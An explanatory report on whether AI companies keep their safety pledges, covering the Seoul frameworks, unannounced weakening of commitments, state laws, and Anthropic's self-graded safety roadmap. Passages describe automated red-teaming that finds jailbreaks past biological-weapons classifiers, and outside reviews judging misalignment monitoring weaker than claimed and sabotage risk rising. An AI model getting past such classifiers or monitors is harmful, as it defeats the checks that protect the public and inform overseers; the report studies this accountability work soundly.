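The next big pledge was easier to check because it required a published document by a deadline. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

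The publication dates below come mainly from the records that Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, assembled for a study of how frameworks change:

| Result | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the summit | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published during the summit | Cohere, apparently on the second day |
| Published a draft during the summit | xAI, which finished its framework in August 2025 |
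| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Eight of the 16 signatories published their safety frameworks before the summit began. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had little left to do because they had published theirs before signing. Four others published in the final week. This is an unimpressive record, since a company can write a document without anyone else's help. But the deadline does seem to have prompted some companies to publish, because the rush in early February is hard to explain otherwise.

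METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four more companies signed later. Magic had a framework in July 2024, and Nvidia published one a week after the summit. 01.AI and Minimax have published none. That makes 12 frameworks from 20 signatories, and Zhu still counted 12 in September 2026.

Two outside groups tracked whether companies kept the pledge, and their results seem to conflict. METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists ten of the original 16 signatories as having published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the 16 had not fulfilled every part of the pledge.

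METR and the Midas Project counted different things. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records only whether a framework exists and says that listing one does not endorse its substance. It notes that IBM has summarised its existing practices and Samsung has published a framework for on-device AI, but it does not list either company among those with a full framework. The Midas Project also judged what the frameworks said. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and it gave six companies an F. If the six organisations without a full framework all fell short, so did four of the ten that had published one, including Meta and xAI.

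METR's count is easier to verify, because two people checking the same website should agree. The Midas Project's is closer to what the companies promised, but it depends on judgements, such as whether a risk threshold is too vague.

### What do the frameworks promise?

A vague safety framework is hard to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

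These scores measure how much a framework commits a company to, not how much of it the company has done. The standard is deliberately high, and the researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, a company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most frameworks could be made much stronger using text that already exists. The Emirati company G42 came third, but that result calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

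Several of the weakest areas make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without defining them. Companies often say they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, which lets them skip it without breaking a promise. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

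Even a clear commitment may not describe what happens inside the company. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might do more or less than it publishes. Their example of a company doing less is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI said in its framework that it would share the results of its model evaluations, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results.

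The draft framework that xAI published for the Paris summit also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. xAI published its final framework the month after it released Grok 4, and removed the thresholds. Until then, the draft was all xAI had offered to meet its Seoul pledge, though the company could argue that a draft is not binding.

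xAI made other commitments weaker at the same time. The draft had promised that outside experts would test its safeguards by attacking them. The August version said only that xAI "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications.

### How often do companies announce what they changed?

The Seoul signatories expected their approaches to evolve and promised to be open about changes and give their reasons. Zhu, a researcher at the University of Oxford, tested how well readers can tell what has changed from the companies' own explanations. Zhu compared versions of the companies' AI frameworks, much the same method that exposed Shell's missing 2035 target.

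Zhu collected every public version of the 12 frameworks that could be found, along with each company's changelog, announcement or marked-up copy. Seven companies had published more than one version. From these, Zhu chose 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including new ones, in three steps:

1. **Match the commitments.** Each one in the old version was either kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document. Commitments that appeared only in the new version counted as additions.
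2. **Decide whether the change was material.** It was if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, but rewording at the same strength did not.
3. **Check the company's explanation.** A change was announced if someone who read only the explanation would learn that this commitment had moved in this direction. It was partly announced if the explanation named the commitment or its general topic but not what had happened to it. Otherwise it was silent.

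For eight of the pairs, the company had published an explanation in the form of a changelog or announcement:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
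| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

Zhu calculates the undisclosed share in two ways. The strict rate treats partly announced changes as undisclosed, and the lenient rate does not:

Strict: (118 + 134) ÷ 392 ≈ 64%

Lenient: 118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30%

The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no explanation for any of them. Zhu leaves the 88 material changes in those pairs out of both rates. Counting them as silent changes would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. On this evidence, xAI did not keep its Seoul promise to explain revisions.

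OpenAI's April 2025 revision included a silent change. In the earlier version, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. The new version left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and the 12-item changelog did not include this change.

Google DeepMind only partly announced a change in its September 2025 revision. One of its thresholds concerned AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress. The new one referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number or dates. The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions, so readers knew the thresholds had changed but were unlikely to guess that this one had become less precise.

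Meta explicitly disclosed a bigger change in its changelog. In its first framework, Meta said it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. The 2026 version allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. But Meta had earlier replaced the first framework's file without changing the version number. The replacement no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones, and outsiders could discover this only if they had kept a copy of the original.

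### Were most of the changes for the worse?

Zhu found that about three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48%:

230 ÷ (392 + 88) ≈ 48%

Neither figure measures whether a framework became better or worse overall, because one removed commitment can matter more than ten new ones. Some of the removed commitments may also have been impractical.

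Companies announced strengthened commitments more fully than weakened ones. By the strict measure, they failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the rates were similar, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned the topic of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to say which way it had changed. Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide anything. People who write changelogs tend to describe the changes they had in mind and can miss smaller ones.

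The strict rate is fairly reliable, but the lenient rate is less so. A Claude model made the first pass through the commitments and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded them independently. An earlier round of coding gave a strict rate of 67%, close to the final 64%, but a lenient rate of 53% instead of 30%, which suggests that the line between "silent" and "partly announced" is hard to draw. However, the strict rate falls to 49% if a whole section counts as announced whenever the company announced any change in it.

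A marked-up copy showing every edit solves most of this problem. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its revisions, which the rates above leave out. Zhu traced one copy in full and found that it marked all five material changes, while the written summaries published with it left two of them unclear. However, Anthropic published no marked-up copy for its largest revision, in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause development unilaterally.

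### Where the companies stood in 2026

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The previous grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), where an A is worth 4.0 and an F zero.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
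| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral AI | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The top three companies' scores barely changed. OpenAI lost half a grade because its score fell by 0.03, which took it just across a grade boundary. xAI fell much further. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but 17 months after the deadline the Index still recommended that they publish a full framework.

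Besides broken promises, the Index's grades cover how models perform on safety tests, how companies treat whistleblowers and whether they endorsed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could therefore keep every promise it had made and still get a poor grade. The Index isn't fully independent of the framework study, because it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, although the Index's own panel decides the grades. Both the Index and the study rely mainly on what companies publish.

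The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some of the new conditions depend on competitors. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly risky system without comparable protection, and Google DeepMind's allows it to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released.

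A reasonable argument for such conditions is that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops while a careless one carries on. But Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Each company could justify lower standards by citing its competitors', without breaking its own framework.

It is less clear whether these changes break the Seoul commitments. The commitments allow a company to release a dangerous model if safeguards keep the risk below the company's threshold, so Meta's new rule could comply. A condition based on what competitors do is harder to reconcile with a promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

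In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow down or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three set the condition that other companies stop too, under terms that everyone could verify. None of them said exactly what would trigger a pause or who would decide. By the standards of the first section, these statements are aspirations, which makes them weaker than the older promises that set targets a company could miss.

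### Which pledges now have legal force?

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, makes it riskier for a company to misreport how well it follows its own framework. The law requires large AI developers to publish a framework, review it every year, and publish any materially changed version with a justification within 30 days of the change.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. ZwillGen, another law firm, says the law also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. A California Assembly analysis notes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

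Suppose a developer's framework says that it will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The law would treat three ways of breaking that promise differently:

- If the developer skips the test and says that it followed its framework, it has probably made an illegal false statement.
- If it skips the test and says nothing, it may still be liable. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can face a fine for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation.
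- If it first removes the promise, publishes the new framework and gives a reason, it has probably complied with the law.

SB 53's rules for AI frameworks therefore work roughly like emissions disclosure rules. They make the company's own account more reliable, but the company still decides how much to promise. A company worried about liability could also describe its compliance more vaguely.

The penalty is modest, at up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. Enel's bondholders receive about 27 times that amount each year because the company missed its emissions target.

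The law requires companies to justify changes, but a company can give a good reason for a revision without listing the commitments it altered, so readers may not be able to find them. Zhu found a strict rate of 60% for the three revisions published before the law took effect and 67% for the five published afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement. Zhu recommends that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction.

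Two other states have gone further in some respects. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals in California included third-party audits, but the final law left them out.

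### The White House Accord of 2026

Companies again made voluntary promises at the federal level on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

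The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, with no penalty for missing the deadline. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. As of 6 December, the first deadline was 25 days away, so it was too early to say whether the companies had kept this promise.

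The accord is easier to check than the 2023 commitments because it has dates. In January, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But hiring an auditor is an activity goal, and the result depends on what the auditor examines, what it can publish and whom it has to please. The companies are to hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system.

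## What happened when an AI company graded its own safety roadmap?

Anthropic has reported results for seven dated goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap and says it met six. On a stricter reading, it clearly met three and missed two, and it has published too little to judge the other two. Its update log shows how the goals changed, but outsiders can't inspect most of the work behind the grades.

### From a promise to pause to a list of goals

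The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's safety framework. Earlier versions set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections a model at each level would need. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and added the roadmap and the Risk Report. In the Risk Report, Anthropic assesses every three to six months how much danger its models pose.

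Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the roadmap's contents as "not hard commitments but rather public goals." The company promises to grade its progress openly. It can change the goals but says it will try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights now appears only among the recommendations for the industry.

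In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund describe a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher danger level would have triggered expensive protections or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A company can more easily grade itself honestly when a bad grade has minor consequences. But milder consequences also lower *L*, the loss from a miss, which reduces the pressure to do the work.

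### What the critics objected to

Williams and Freund at first disliked the update, mainly because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote had let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without similar protections. They would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it won't follow. But they wanted more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals, and they warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

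Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objecting that the policy contained almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, but it decides what counts as a good argument.

The dispute was still going in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitments in a list of reasons to doubt the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, such as supporting California's SB 53 and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. Such sacrifices are some evidence of what the company intends, but they are little help in predicting whether it will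 meet a particular goal by a particular date.

If Anthropic misses a roadmap goal, the main harm is to its reputation. It uses a separate compliance framework to meet SB 53's requirements, so a missed goal probably has no legal consequence, although a false statement about catastrophic risk could still have one.

### Seven goals and their results

Anthropic set five of these goals on 19 February 2026. It added the other two, for security prototypes, on 2 April because the first goal required it to set further goals for each project it chose. The wording of the goals comes from *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old versions, and the results come from the log on the roadmap page.

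| Goal as first worded | Target date | Anthropic's result | Reported | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have "selected and begun" one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed | 2 April | Two named projects, each with a dated goal |
| Write "a comprehensive internal report" on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March, with no new goal afterwards | 2 April and 5 May | The completion date |
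| "Develop and share a set of ambitious policy proposals" | 1 July 2026 | Completed | 8 July | A published policy framework |
| For a highly secure research environment, "an inventory of needed components and preliminary analysis of costs and timelines" | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" in substance | 19 October | A description of the prototype and inventory |
| Build a prototype for "reliably, provably" signing a model's outputs | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in full | 19 October | A description, and one harmless fault it caught |
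| Keep Claude's public Constitution up to date, check training data against it and "thoroughly red-team our alignment arguments" | 1 October 2026 | Retired | 19 October | The Constitution, system cards and Risk Reports |
| Develop an internal method that "matches or exceeds" bug bounty participants at defeating safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 | 19 October | Results of 24 comparisons |

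The first five are activity goals, so meeting them shows that Anthropic did the work, not that its models became safer.

### The goal with a stated test

Anthropic blocks dangerous requests with classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It pays outsiders through a bug bounty to find jailbreaks, which are ways around those classifiers. The red-teaming goal was to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined.

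In February, Anthropic said the deciding evidence would be a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's. It then compared an automated system with human submissions from bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered eight questions about biological weapons for each of three generations of classifier, making 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

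This is the best-supported result on the roadmap. Anthropic set the test eight months before it announced the result, and the system had to compete with people paid to succeed. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet the goal, but it did so almost three months early.

The 24 results are a little less decisive than they look because they are not independent: the same eight questions appear three times each. If we count them as eight tests, a system that matches the best human on only 69% of questions would still do so on all eight about one time in 20 (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

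The system could beat the best submission on each question and still find less than the participants did together. For example, a hundred participants might find ten different routes past a classifier while the system finds one better route. The system would win the comparison, but engineers might learn more from the ten. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, while the reported comparison covered only biological ones.

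Anthropic plans to publish a more detailed account. It could also let an outside group repeat the comparison on a few questions the company has not seen, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

### A finished report and no new goal

The data-retention goal concerned customers whose conversations Anthropic does not store. Not storing them protects the customers' privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished its internal report three days early, then had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May, within the limit, it announced that it would not publish one.

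Whether this counts as full success depends on which part of the goal you judge it by. In the summary, Anthropic said it would complete the analysis and "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it", but the details below allowed it to set none. It seems fair to judge by the details because they are more specific, though someone who read only the summary would have expected a new goal.

Anthropic said it had started a major project to improve data retention for some future models, and that other internal processes would keep the work moving well enough without a public date. That may be true, but it means the report led to a project that outsiders can't easily call late. Anthropic's main argument for having a roadmap is that public dates help get work done, so it would be useful to know why this project didn't need one.

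### The security prototype that moved

One of the two projects Anthropic chose in April was a small prototype of an extremely secure version of its research environment. The full idea included networks cut off from the outside world, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security. The first phase, due on 15 May, was only an inventory of the components needed and an early analysis of costs and timelines.

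Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It wanted to put the people and money into a broader security goal first, which it expected to improve safety more. It also doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. The delay was four and a half months on a task originally meant to take six weeks, but Anthropic announced it in advance and gave reasons an outsider could assess.

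In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments, run work in them to measure lost productivity, and listed the controls it would need. It now planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests its doubts in May had eased. But it "did not focus on" the physical controls, "in favor of other work".

Anthropic did more than the first phase required in one respect, since it built a prototype when it had promised only an inventory and an analysis. But its account does not mention the promised analysis of timelines. The physical controls were part of the wider project, so leaving them out may not count as missing the dated goal. A short list of deliverables, each marked done or not done, would have shown what was completed more clearly than "broadly achieved".

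The other project was a way to verify that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, so that an intruder could not secretly swap or alter the model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live systems. It also renamed the technique from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it now thinks there are several ways to get high assurance. Anthropic doesn't say whether the prototype can sign outputs "provably", which was the original goal, though the broader approach may be good engineering.

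### The alignment goal that was retired

Claude's Constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave. The goal due on 1 October had several parts, and Anthropic reported on them separately:

| Part of the goal | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done |
| Check a representative sample of training data against it | Done at first, then stopped as a routine |
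| Use interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) in alignment assessments | Done, with results in all recent system cards |
| Thoroughly red-team the arguments that its models are aligned | Done, but less extensively than intended |

Eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" while it considers which goals work best for alignment. It did not say whether the goal had been met or missed. By its own account, at least one part fell short, so the accurate grade would have been "partly met". Describing a goal as retired after its deadline also gives readers a different impression than describing it as missed, even when the log contains the same facts.

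Anthropic stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing its existing reviews had not already caught. A later repeat on another sample also flagged nothing. Either the data was clean or the check wasn't sensitive enough. Anthropic could find out which by planting known violations in the data and counting how many the check finds. It does not say whether it has tried this.

Anthropic had already changed one part of the goal in July. It had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates", but after the change, the 90 days began only when it deployed a model trained on the new version. If Anthropic revised the Constitution internally on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the deadline for publishing it would be 30 May under the old rule and 30 August under the new one. There is a good case for publishing the version that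 deployed models follow, but Anthropic logged the change as a clarification even though it allows a longer wait.

Since October, the roadmap has had no dated goal of its own for alignment, one of the four areas that the RSP says it will cover. Anthropic has retained the 90-day promise as a minimum. Elsewhere on the page, it still lists "systematic alignment audits" among the things it expects to have in place by the time AI can automate research, perhaps in early 2027.

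### Six out of seven, or three?

The lenient count accepts Anthropic's own grades and its latest deadlines. The strict count requires Anthropic's published account to show that it did everything in the original wording by the original date.

| Goal | Lenient | Strict | Reason for the strict result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start security projects | Met | Met | Reported one day after the deadline |
| Data-retention report | Met | Met | The details allowed Anthropic to set no new goal |
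| Policy proposals | Met | Unclear | Reported a week late, with no completion date |
| Secure environment, first phase | Met | Missed | Original deadline passed |
| Signing prototype | Met | Unclear | No statement that the signing is provable |
| Constitution and alignment | Not met | Missed | Less red-teaming than planned |
| Automated red-teaming | Met | Met | Passed the stated test early |
| **Total met** | **6 of 7** | **3 of 7** | |

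The difference comes from three goals. For the secure environment, the dispute is over whether a company may move a deadline and still claim success. The other two are disputed because information is missing, and Anthropic could resolve each with one more sentence. If both turned out to have been met, the strict total would rise to five.

Counting by the archive's headings produces yet another total, five goals, because the headings group the security projects together. Three goals are marked "Completed" and one "Retired". In the heading for the fifth, the policy proposals, Anthropic says it considers its published framework to fulfil the goal. The security projects have the status "Completed September 30, 2026", without the log's qualification "broadly achieved".

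Six out of seven is 86%, close to the 88% success rate among firms that reported a result for their 2020 climate targets. But with only seven goals, changing one verdict would move the rate by 14 percentage points. Anthropic also chose how hard the goals were. It said it was "highly confident" about the two due on 1 April, and both are among the three that pass the strict test.

### What the archive shows, and what redaction hides

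Anthropic kept much better records of these changes than most of the companies in earlier sections. Between 2 April and 19 October, it posted 12 dated entries on the roadmap page, and its archive has the full text and target date of each former goal. None of the goals that came due disappeared. By contrast, Zhu found many unannounced changes in the safety framework that Anthropic rewrote in February.

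The log can also help readers rule out a suspected delay. In July, Anthropic changed the page's deadline for the secure environment from 15 September to 30 September. The archive shows that the company had already set the date to 30 September on 5 May, so the July change corrected a typing error, as Anthropic said, rather than quietly extending the deadline by two weeks.

However, the log has no fixed reporting date. Anthropic reported on the goals due on 30 September and 1 October almost three weeks later, in a batch of five entries. The delay was short, but the roadmap set no limit on it.

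The bigger limit is that the public roadmap is redacted. Anthropic says it removes sensitive intellectual property and details that would help attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can read the full text. This provides some internal accountability, because staff can compare the full goals with what they see at work. Williams and Freund note that staff can also report possible breaches of the RSP anonymously.

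Outsiders can read the policy framework, the Constitution and the system cards, but they have only Anthropic's summary of the data-retention report, both prototypes and the red-teaming comparison. Some secrecy is reasonable, but an outside reviewer could read the report or inspect the prototypes and publish only whether each matched its goal.

### Which goals come due next?

Five goals were open after the October update:

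| Goal | Target date | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on evaluators embedded in AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Publishing the proposal |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | A system that investigates effectively with little or no human help |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for problems |
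| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Publishing a proposal, or an explanation of why not |
| "Leveling up across the board" in security | 1 July 2027 | "A strong majority" of a list of improvements |

Only the first is due in December 2026. Anthropic had not reported on it by 24 November, and in the first week of December the deadline was still more than a week away.

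The goals due on 1 January will be a harder test than most of the earlier ones, because they require working systems rather than documents. They also leave more room for generous grading. For example, Anthropic has not said what share of attacks the automated system must investigate correctly. In the security goal, "a strong majority" could mean 60% of the list or 90%, and the company could finish the easiest items first. Anthropic can meet the goal for a framework on pace by explaining why it didn't write one, so that goal is nearly impossible to miss.

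### When an outsider checks the grade

The Risk Reports offer a useful comparison, because Anthropic grades its own risk there too, but METR has reviewed some of the results.

Anthropic sometimes gives itself a worse grade than before. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised the corresponding rating to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in its classifiers' coverage. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt these reports, because they disclose a lot that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

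In May, however, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk that AI could speed up AI development dangerously by automating research. METR also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

The October review covered misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

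Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Readers can't fully check that judgement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR could still disclose the redactions and list much of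 what was missing.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that the two organisations are socially close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These concerns are serious, given the evidence from Gujarat. But METR has repeatedly published criticism that Anthropic can't have welcomed, whereas a reviewer that only wanted to please the company would probably have reported just that "the risk is low".

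METR's reviews covered the sections on misalignment and automated research, but not the roadmap. Its access to internal documents could make it well placed to check the roadmap too. It is much easier to determine whether Anthropic built a prototype by 30 September than whether its models are safe. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. A dated goal with a stated test is one of the few exceptions.

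### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This goal concerns capability rather than safety, but the grading raises the same questions. OpenAI based the claim on "our measurements" and published data on how its researchers use AI agents, including how much code they write and how many experiments they run. Those figures show that the agents are useful, but not that they meet the definition, because the definition gives no success rate. It requires only that a system "can" do the longer tasks, which is true whether the system finishes nine in ten of them or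 two in ten.

Anthropic's red-teaming goal was easier to judge because it included a specific rival to beat. OpenAI could have made its own goal easier to judge by choosing a fixed set of tasks in advance and reporting what share the system completed. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it still has time to define what would count as one.

### Do other developers publish goals like these?

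No other major AI developer appears to publish a list of dated safety goals and then report its own results against them. OpenAI's intern goal had a date and a result, but it wasn't about safety. The White House Accord does set deadlines related to safety, but none has passed yet.

Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would copy the roadmap and the Risk Reports, and feared that they would copy only the weaker commitments. So far there is more evidence of the second outcome. Meta loosened its rule on releasing risky models two months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not adopt a roadmap. The timing alone can't show that Meta was following Anthropic's example.

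## How can an outsider judge whether an AI safety roadmap is credible?

An outsider can judge a safety roadmap one goal at a time, by checking how the company worded the goal, what records it keeps, who grades the result and what consequences a miss would have. The evidence for these criteria is uneven. A randomised experiment supports independent grading, while the support for naming an owner is mostly argument. On a scoring sheet with ten criteria, Anthropic's red-teaming goal gets 11 of 18 available points, its retired alignment goal 10 of 20 and its open security goal 8 of 18.

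### The scoring sheet

Each goal gets 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion. The last column gives the strongest kind of evidence that the criterion matters. In an experiment, researchers assigned the feature at random. In a comparison, they compared companies with other companies or with a stricter standard. Cases are examples or counts without a comparison group.

| Criterion | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Best evidence |
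|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Result | An activity alone | A mix, or an activity that usually produces the result | A measured result | Comparison |
| 2. Completion test | None | A test that leaves the company much of the judgement | Named evidence and a pass mark | Cases |
| 3. Date and steps | No date | A final date | A final date and dated steps before it | Cases |
| 4. Owner and resources | Neither | One of the two | A named role and a minimum budget or staff | Argument |
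| 5. Archive | No old versions | Some old versions | Every version, with dates | Cases |
| 6. Change log | None | Changes without their direction or reason | Every change, with direction and reason | Cases |
| 7. Misses | No report | The facts, but less visibly or without calling it a miss | A plain statement, as visible as the successes | Cases |
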